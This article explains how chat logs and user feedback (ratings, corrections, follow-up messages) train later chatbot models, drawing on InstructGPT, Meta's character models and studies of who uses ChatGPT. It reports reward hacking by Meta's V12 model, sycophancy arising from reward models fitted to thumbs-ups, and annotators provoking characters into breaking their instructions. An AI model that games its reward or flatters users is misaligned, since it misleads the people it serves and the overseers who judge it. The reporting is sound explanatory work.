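# Who Gives the Feedback When Chat Logs Train the Next AI Model

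## What counts as user feedback, and why does it matter who gives it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The companies behind chatbots keep records of what people type, what the model answers and how people react, and they use some of those records to train later versions. User feedback is the part of the record that shows how a user judged an answer, such as a click on a thumbs-up, a typed complaint or a second try at the same question. The people whose chats, ratings or reactions go into training make up the feedback population. They chose to use the product, and many also chose to press a button, rather than being picked at random, so they may want different things from a chatbot than other people do. Such a difference between a sample and the wider population, caused by how people came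 to be in the sample, is called a selection effect.

### How human judgements enter training

Training begins without any feedback. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the model InstructGPT, gives an example from the older GPT-3. When asked what a list in a few lines of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. The options are a plausible continuation of the text, since quizzes look like this, but they are useless as an answer.

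Their remedy had three steps. First, paid workers called labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Records of which answer a person judged better are called preference data. The researchers used these to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt by predicting how much a labeller would like it. Third, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts from customers, the reward model scored them without any human judging, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly.

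The effect was large enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, though OpenAI had hired them too.

A little arithmetic shows what the reward model's score means. The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

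P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training uses the same formula to work from judgements to scores, so if 73% of the judgements favour A, the gap moves towards 1. The scores therefore reflect how often each answer was preferred by whoever did the judging. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternatives shown.

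Users are one of several influences on how a model is trained, and nobody outside the companies can measure how large that influence is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now supplement human feedback, which remains central, with synthetic data generated from written statements of how a model should behave. Much of the human feedback does not come from ordinary users. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest ones.

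### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by a user, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a written comment, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the company or a researcher infers from the user's behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four negative categories, in which the user rephrases the request, tells the model it was wrong, tells it how to correct the mistake, or asks for something the answer left out. The paper also counts typed praise such as "Great job!" as implicit feedback, though it is close to explicit feedback.

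In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user gets a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The company can learn from this request that the chart fell short, even though the user never pressed a rating button. In 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, mostly complaints. This kind of feedback is attractive to companies because asking people for a rating can disrupt what they are doing. But it is hard to interpret. The researchers found that some of the praise came from users who were pleased that the model had gone along with a request it should have refused.

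Some corrections should apply only to the user who gives them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That correction is reasonable, but a model shouldn't apply it to everyone who asks for pasta. They had a language model judge whether negative feedback from real English conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that only about 48% should. A human checker agreed with 86% of the model's judgments in a sample of 165, so the figure is rough, but about half of these complaints seem to reflect what one person wanted.

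### ChatGPT as a research preview

For several years, OpenAI had offered its language models through a programming interface (an API) used mainly by developers and researchers. On 30 November 2022, it made ChatGPT available free on a website as a research preview, an early release intended partly to collect use and feedback from the public. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that the purpose was "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". The company encouraged people to report problematic answers through the ChatGPT interface and said it was particularly interested in harms that might arise in ordinary use.

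*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the feedback options the interface offered by May 2023. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it. Clicking either one opened a text box and checkboxes for faults such as a false or unhelpful answer. Users who asked for a second attempt could mark it as better, worse or the same.

The launch also came with a competition, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), which offered up to twenty people $500 each in API credits for feedback sent in by the end of December. Entrants had to be adults with a ChatGPT account, and residents of Brazil, Italy, Vietnam, Quebec and several other places could not take part. API credits are worth most to people who write software, so the prize probably favoured them. But a third of the marks went to ideas for bringing in feedback "from a larger set of stakeholders", which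 suggests that OpenAI already thought the pool of people giving feedback was too narrow.

OpenAI says on its page for GPT-4, the successor released in March 2023, that the human feedback it used to improve the model's behaviour included feedback from ChatGPT users, but it doesn't say how much. Cooper and Zafiroglu add that OpenAI combined user reports of untrue answers with further comparison data to train reward models, which reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up.

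### Whose preferences shaped InstructGPT

Aligning a model means making it behave as some set of people intend. Eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Ouyang and colleagues published a paper with a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which is unusually frank for a company document. The details date from 2022, when the company was much smaller (ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025), but the section's breakdown of who influences the model is still useful.

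The labellers, about 40 contractors who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, had the most direct influence. They agreed with one another on about 73% of examples, but most comparisons were judged by only one labeller to limit costs, so the data omits much of their disagreement.

The researchers also shaped the labellers' feedback. They wrote the instructions, settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

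The prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into a test page determined most of what the model practised on, and a customer building a product may not want what the product's users want. The customers were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's social circle.

Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that labellers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. They note that the models may also affect a wider population, which had no part in the process. They doubt that a complete answer exists, since no single system can match everyone's preferences at once, and they suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

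### Three ways in which users shape a later model

Users supply the prompts, which determine the range of topics a model practises on. A gap in the prompts can become a gap in the model's abilities, and careful labellers can do little about it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. They guessed that few training prompts had contained a false premise, so the model had had little practice at rejecting one.

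Users also rate the answers, and a model trained on ratings learns the preferences its raters share. Early ChatGPT was long-winded, which OpenAI attributed partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Those trainers worked for the company, but a reward model fitted to the public's ratings would learn the public's preferences in the same way.

The remaining route doesn't require any rating to enter the training data. A company can give two versions of a model to different groups of users, compare how people respond, and keep the version that does better. Lambert likens the choice between two answers in ChatGPT to the A/B tests that technology firms run on new features, and notes that some companies may use such choices only to compare models. Which version the company keeps depends largely on what it measures. It can easily count how often people return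 and how long they stay, but neither measures whether the model helped them. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its public rules for its models, that it intends to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company itself decides which time is beneficial.

### A default that two groups would set differently

Who gives the feedback matters most for defaults. A default is how a model behaves when the user gives no instruction, for example on tone, length or stance. OpenAI describes it as the assistant's "best guess", which users can override.

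Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up only the invoices marked as paid. People who use spreadsheets every day mostly want only the formula, while beginners mostly want to know where to type it and what each part does. Neither group mentions this in the request. Say 80% of the practised users and 30% of the beginners prefer the bare formula to one with an explanation (the numbers are invented). If practised users supply nine out of ten ratings, the bare formula wins 75% of the comparisons and becomes the default. But if beginners are four-fifths of the people who ask, and ratings came from each group in proportion, the same preferences would give the bare formula only 40%, and the explained version would become the default.

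This example may overstate the problem, for two reasons. A model that can recognise a beginner from the wording of the question can serve both groups, so the problem is worst when the prompt contains no clue to the user's experience. A beginner can also send one more message asking for the steps. Asking works less well for defaults that people do not notice, such as how readily a model agrees with them or which side of a dispute it treats as the reasonable one.

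### From the public to the training data

Whether the people who give feedback are a skewed group depends on whom they are supposed to represent, which could be current users or the whole public. If it is the public, selection happens in four stages. First, only some people use the chatbot. Second, only some users have accounts and settings that allow the company to train on their chats. Third, only some of those users react in a way that the company can record. In an exploratory survey of 526 ChatGPT users, which does not represent users in general, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and that about a third of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback did not know they could. Fourth, the company keeps only some of the records for training.

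Differences between groups multiply across the stages. Suppose two groups are the same size, but members of the first are twice as likely to use the chatbot, one and a half times as likely to have a setting that permits training, and twice as likely to react. If the company keeps the same share of records from both, it ends up with six records from the first group for every one from the second (2 × 1.5 × 2), even though no single stage favoured the first group by more than two to one. Frequent use widens the gap further, because a person who chats every day leaves more records than one who chats once a month, unless the company limits how many it takes from each person. Ouyang and colleagues set that limit at 200 prompts per customer.

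## How do chat logs become training data for the next model?

Companies publish little about what happens between a chat and a training run, but Meta is an exception. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters, which people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released eight more by the following spring, training each partly on chats with the one before. The goal was engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much they chatted. General assistants have other goals, so the results may not apply to them, but most of the steps are standard.

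### Selecting the chats

The characters generate millions of conversations, far more than Meta can use, so software first filters them. It removes conversations that break the safety rules or contain details that could identify somebody. A small language model then turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the software discards most prompts whose embeddings are very close to others. If a thousand people open with almost the same greeting, the software may keep only a few of those greetings. This reduces wasteful repetition in training, but the remaining data no longer shows how common each request was.

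Meta restores some of the balance with stratified sampling, which means sorting the chats into groups and drawing a chosen share from each. Suppose a fifth of the original chats were in Spanish, but only an eighth of those left after pruning are. The sampler can draw more Spanish chats until they make up a fifth again. Meta groups chats by language, region, the user's purpose and conversation length, among other things. The target for each group is either its share of the original traffic or a level Meta sets. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because Meta considers first impressions critical.

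No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. A character that attracts 15% of all chats therefore loses four-fifths of its weight, and the people who talk mainly to that character lose influence too. Nie and colleagues mention no cap per person, so somebody who chats for hours with many characters can still count far more than an occasional user.

Sampling can also unintentionally change whose chats are selected. For reinforcement learning, Meta wanted prompts that the current model handled badly, so it first chose those whose answers got the lowest average scores from the reward model. But long conversations got low scores regardless of answer quality, so romantic chats and role-play were overrepresented fourfold. Meta then switched to prompts whose answers varied widely in score, a better sign that the model sometimes handled them badly.

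### Paid raters supply the main score

Trained annotators make the most important judgements in Meta's system. An annotator reads a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranks possible next answers by how engaging they are. Some annotators work from logged chats, and others talk to the character themselves. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite weak answers. In a separate exercise, they try to provoke characters into breaking their instructions. The rate of such breaches fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, and Nie and colleagues credit the annotators' labels and rewrites for the drop.

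Meta drops some pairs whose answers differ too much in length or in the number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn that longer is better. It trains the reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. This is the source of the formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers one answer, written σ below. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

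loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is everything that came before the answer, including the character's instructions, y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives the annotator's choice a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the chance is 27%, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores more.

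Annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair and trained reward models on their judgments. The trained models matched a randomly chosen annotator's judgment only about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. The models' scores are therefore a poor guide to questions on which people disagree.

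Preference data also goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on judgements up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on September's logged chats, but only 57% on October's. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Meta had to keep collecting new judgements as the model and the chats changed.

The reward model also gave higher scores to English answers even when the user wrote in Hindi, and the chat model sometimes replied in English or added unrequested translations. Meta collected extra preference pairs and new training examples to correct this, and the rate of wrong-language replies on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. Replies in the wrong language are easy to detect, but Meta would have had more trouble noticing if the annotators' taste in humour or advice had differed from that of Hindi-speaking users.

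### Why thumbs-ups make a poor reward

Meta also trained models to predict how real users would react to an answer, for example whether they would continue the chat within ten minutes, add a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. Each of these models estimates the chance of one reaction, with this loss:

loss = −s · log σ(u(x, y)) − (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))

The value of s is 1 if the user reacted that way and 0 if not, and u is the model's score for answer y in conversation x. If the model predicts a 90% chance that the user will continue, the loss is 0.11 when the user continues and 2.30 when the user leaves.

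The difference between the two formulas explains many of the later problems. An annotator compares answers within one conversation, so anything that depends only on the conversation adds equally to both scores and cancels in the subtraction. A user normally sees only one answer, so the effect of the conversation stays in the score. If people give more thumbs-ups in one kind of chat, a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of chat, however good or bad the answer was. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Their reward models also relied too much on signs that the user had been happy or unhappy earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

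The timing of feedback also distorted the signal. Users often ignored a clarifying question and later gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to skip the question and write at length. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when they were saying thanks or good night. A reward model fitted to those reactions favours flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

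In a small study, predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. Meta kept these two signals as extra scores for choosing training examples, but decided against using any user signal directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### From scores to a new model

Meta chooses those examples by rejection sampling. For each selected prompt, the system picks a suitable model from a pool, generates several answers, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, although the public only talks to versions with 70 billion. Training therefore usually pairs a prompt from a logged chat with a new answer that the user never saw.

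The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Meta starts again from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model, and trains it on a mix of examples from user chats, in-house chats, safety data, demonstrations of tool use and some of Llama's original training material. Meta then runs a short round of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses this round to fix urgent safety and style problems. The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model.

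The choice of prompts mattered a great deal at this last stage. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from chats with the latest version and the other on prompts from chats with earlier versions. In a test with users, those who chatted with the first model chatted 10.6% more than those who chatted with the second. Chats can also pass on stylistic habits that nobody rewarded. In another experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

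### What happened when users tried the new versions

Meta runs a seven-day A/B test of each candidate on randomly chosen users, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and another 10% on the existing one. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. The table shows the change in each and the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's answer above the old version's.

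| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on user chats | Win rate on in-house chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
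| V14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. By their figures, only six did, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Some of the changes, including V8's loss and V15's gain in breadth, are too small to distinguish from chance.

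V12 failed because training had pushed too hard on the reward model's score, and the chat model had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated, a problem known as reward hacking. V12 had the highest win rate of any version on prompts from user chats, but it did worse than its predecessor on prompts from in-house chats, and real users engaged with it less. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign. Nie and colleagues write that the later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also done well at 66.5%. The 27-point gap between V12's two win rates looks like a better warning sign than the 65% limit.

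### Learning from what users do next

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating carries very little information. Users often give more useful feedback, such as a corrected version of the model's work or a message about what was wrong.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from corrections. Its model suggests code while a programmer types. The software waits until the programmer has moved on, takes the final code from that spot, and has another language model trim it to a sensible length. Tencent then trains the first model to suggest that code at the outset. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, although other improvements in those months may have helped.

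The training data came from programmers at Tencent, but the system worked just as well for outsiders, whose acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. So feedback from a narrow group can serve a wider one, at least for code. Code has to run no matter who wrote it, and most conversations have no comparable test.

In a conversation, the nearest thing to a correction is the user's next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, made an early attempt to train on these messages. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. They checked 223 conversations by hand and found feedback in 77, then had a language model search the whole collection for more. When they compared the model's results with their own labels, only 43% of what it marked was feedback, and it found 58% of the real cases.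 It still gathered about 174,000 examples, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users have more practical reason to complain than to thank the model, because a complaint can get them a better answer.

The researchers trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in between 69% and 81.5% of comparisons. Most of that gain probably didn't come from the feedback, because the originals had only been pretrained and had never learned to chat. When the researchers trained the largest of the three on randomly chosen answers instead, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred it to the original in 75% of cases, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers.

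A newer method uses the complaints directly, without sorting them or turning them into scores. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a model can usually fix an answer once it has read the user's complaint. They train the model to answer as if it had read the complaint beforehand. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under better conditions.

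In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method takes this old answer and computes how likely the model finds each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) with the objection added to the prompt and without it. The training signal for word i is the difference:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

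Here π is the probability that the model gives to a word, x is the conversation before the answer, y_<i is the part of the answer before word i, and o is the user's follow-up message. Suppose the objection lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 50% to 10%. Then A_i is about −1.6, and training makes that continuation less likely even when nobody has objected. The word "YES" is still a good answer, so training keeps it. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would have hardly changed and the model would have learned almost nothing.

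Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These came from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points out of 100. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers, but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' follow-ups.

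Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised its AlpacaEval score by only 1.4 points and lowered its score on the hard questions by 0.6. The selected subset makes up about 3% of WildChat. Training therefore works best on the small share of conversations in which users say what they think of an answer, and users who leave without commenting contribute nothing.

The method can also change a model quickly. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions. Such quick adaptation suits a personal assistant. In a shared model, it might let a fairly small group with consistent complaints shift the defaults, but the experiment had only one simulated user and no competing tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish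 a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour. It also doesn't separate a general fault from a personal wish, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of training continuously while people use the model. A second model judges whether each user reply shows satisfaction. If the reply contains a correction, the second model condenses it into a short hint that guides training word by word. The system adapted to individual users within about ten sessions, but again the users were simulated.

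### How much of a current model rests on user feedback

The European Union requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover user data as well as public datasets, scraped web pages and synthetic data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model partly on data from users of products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and material created by vendors and experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, includes chats and coding sessions from people who either allow training or click a thumb or feedback button. It also lists preference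 data, synthetic data and data from employees' use of unreleased models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, lists data from users of Google's products and their interactions with the model among the sources.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how many chats or ratings they used, or what share of the later training came from users. They also don't say whether they use a thumbs-up as a reward, as a way of finding faults or only as a statistic, or how much weight it gets relative to a paid rater's judgement. Google's list of sources gives no proportions either. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries, found that vague and incomplete information was a general problem. Fuller answers to the EU's questions might not help much here. *Quality Assessment of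 Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. For that purpose, it matters whether a company used somebody's data, not how much the data changed the model.

The amount of user data would be a poor measure of its influence anyway. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Ten million chats of 1,000 tokens each would be less than 0.1% of either total. But the later stages of training can change behaviour with very little data, as they did with InstructGPT and Qwen3-4B.

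User feedback probably matters most where neither an automatic check nor a written rule settles the question, as with tone, length, warmth and whether to ask before answering. Even these depended mainly on paid raters in Meta's system, though Meta asked the raters what was engaging and then tested the results on users. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check the result, so training on those checks depends little on anyone's taste. Companies also set many values and limits themselves. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.7 to behave in line with the values in its constitution, a written statement of how the model should act. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

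A company could measure the influence of user feedback by training the same model with and without it, but none of these companies reports such a comparison. Meta came closest with an experiment that compared prompts from recent chats with prompts from older ones. Changing only the source of the prompts raised depth by 10.6%, more than half the largest gain of any version, without new user ratings.

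Users can also influence a model through earlier models. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If feedback from ChatGPT's users shaped how those models write, some of that influence will have reached GPT-6 Astra through text that OpenAI counts as synthetic.

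## Who used the free previews, and who uses chatbots now?

ChatGPT's first users were mostly men. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's internal data, estimates that about 80% of weekly users in the first few months after the November 2022 launch had typically masculine first names. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, a man was about four times as likely as a woman to be an active user. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist when the study came out, described the early adopters as "mostly men in tech" on the Duke Fuqua School of Business page *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* OpenAI collected its first feedback from the general public from this group.

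### How the early users differed from other people

Few men or women had tried ChatGPT by then. *Who are the users of ChatGPT?* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 survey in which 14% of US adults had used it, and a follow-up in which 18% had. Men and people with a college education reported using it more often. In a German survey, 11% of people used it.

People don't always remember or accurately report what they do online, so Kacperski and colleagues recorded it. They tracked the web visits of 1,068 Germans who had agreed to have tracking software on their computers and phones. They matched the visits from November 2022 to July 2023 with the participants' answers to a survey. Of the participants, 135 (12.6%) opened ChatGPT's website at least once. The researchers estimated how each characteristic related to use when the others stayed the same.

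Among otherwise similar people, an extra 12 years of age cut the odds of using ChatGPT (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it) by 43%, so a person 25 years older than another had about a third of the odds. People with more schooling were more likely to try ChatGPT, but schooling had no clear link with how often or how long they used it. Neither income nor gender made a detectable difference.

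The result for gender may not conflict with the 80% figure, because the two studies measured different things. Kacperski and colleagues counted anyone in Germany who visited at least once in eight months, while OpenAI counted people around the world who were active in a given week. The German estimate was also adjusted for overall internet use and political knowledge. If men and women differ on these, the adjustment could hide a gap in the raw numbers. And 135 users are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

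In the German data, people who knew more about the political system were more likely to try ChatGPT, and so were people who used a wider range of social media, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender, schooling and income. A company that had balanced its early users on those four characteristics would probably still have had too many people who know a lot about politics.

Use was also very uneven among those who tried it. Half of the 135 users spent less than 12 minutes on ChatGPT in total, but the average was about two hours, and the heaviest user spent 39 hours, about a seventh of the group's total. Time is only a rough guide to how much somebody types, but most of a log of this group's chats would probably come from a handful of enthusiasts.

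The German sample was also limited to regular internet users who had volunteered for tracking. The tracking software ran on personal devices, so it missed most use at work, which may be why people with full-time jobs appeared to use ChatGPT less.

Early users in poorer countries used chatbots for different purposes than those in richer countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 54,841 people who used Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The sample included up to 250 users from each country and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. A language model sorted each conversation by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. Schooling was the most common use in two-thirds of countries and tended to be more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1). Leisure tended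 to be more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.69.

Many of these people wrote in English even though it was not the main language where they lived. Daepp and Slaughter found that English was strongly over-represented in Asia and Africa, and that local languages the models handled badly were especially scarce. A model trained on such chats would be trained on the questions that people in these countries ask, but on little text in their languages.

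Because Daepp and Slaughter took similar numbers from each country, their sample gives poorer countries far more weight than a company's raw logs would. They cite an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024.

### OpenAI's study of its own users

By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, roughly 10% of the world's adults. Chatterji and colleagues studied a random sample of messages from more than a million conversations on personal plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled each message by topic and purpose, and no researcher read the text. Six of the seven researchers had positions at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that nobody outside the company can check.

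The researchers inferred gender from first names, using US Social Security data and an international registry to find names that are strongly masculine or feminine, according to Orland (2025), *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* They excluded users with other names. Among the rest, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study. Name lists make mistakes and work better for some countries than for others, but such errors are unlikely to explain a change this large.

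Men and women still used ChatGPT for somewhat different things. Users with feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, while users with masculine names were relatively more likely to ask for technical help, look for information, and make or edit images. So the change in who uses ChatGPT has probably changed the mix of requests in the logs too.

OpenAI's summary describes adoption as "resembling the general adult population". This is fair for gender but not for age. Among users who had told OpenAI their age, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages, far more than their share of the adult population. The blog post suggests that younger users may be more willing to give their age, which would inflate the figure. But the German tracking data, which didn't depend on what people told OpenAI, also showed much heavier use among the young.

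Work makes up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. People who joined later sent slightly more of these personal messages than earlier users, but most messages were personal in every group, including the first people to join. The share of messages about work varied with education and occupation. It was about 37% for users without a bachelor's degree, 48% for those with some graduate education, and 57% for people in computer-related jobs.

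Three broad topics covered almost 80% of conversations. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, made up about 28% over the whole period, and so did writing. Finding information made up about 21%, but Orland reports that its share rose from 14% in June 2024 to 24.4% in June 2025, just ahead of writing, which had fallen from about 35%. Tutoring and teaching alone made up about a tenth of all messages, while computer programming made up only 4.2% and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

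The people who joined ChatGPT first still used it the most in 2025, although every later group had also increased its use. These early adopters, who were mostly male, therefore influence the logs more than their share of today's users would suggest.

The study left out company and university accounts and anyone who had given an age under 18. Gülen (2025) reports in *There are more women using ChatGPT than men now* that it also left out people who had asked OpenAI not to train on their data. This is helpful here because the remaining messages come from roughly the group whose chats OpenAI can use for training, though it would be a weakness in a study of how the public uses chatbots. The statistics cannot show how people who opted out differ from those who did not.

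### How the picture had changed by 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI turned the study into a regular series of public statistics called OpenAI Signals. OpenAI says Signals excludes people who have opted out of training. *Download data and methodology* separately describes the gender estimates, which come from a random sample of users' first names, and does not mention opt-outs there. The topic figures therefore describe chats that OpenAI may train on, but the gender figures might describe users in general.

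The sampling changed too. The 2025 study picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. Signals picks messages at random, so a conversation with fifty messages counts fifty times as much as one with a single message. This better reflects the volume of text in the logs, but small differences between the study and Signals may not be real changes.

Users under 35 still sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages in the first quarter of 2026, though older users were gaining, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), published in May. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that over the previous year the share of messages from people aged 35 or over had risen by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia but had barely changed in much of Southeast Asia.

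More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026). The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The labellers who judged InstructGPT's answers in 2022 mostly spoke English, so a similar team today could not read much of what users write.

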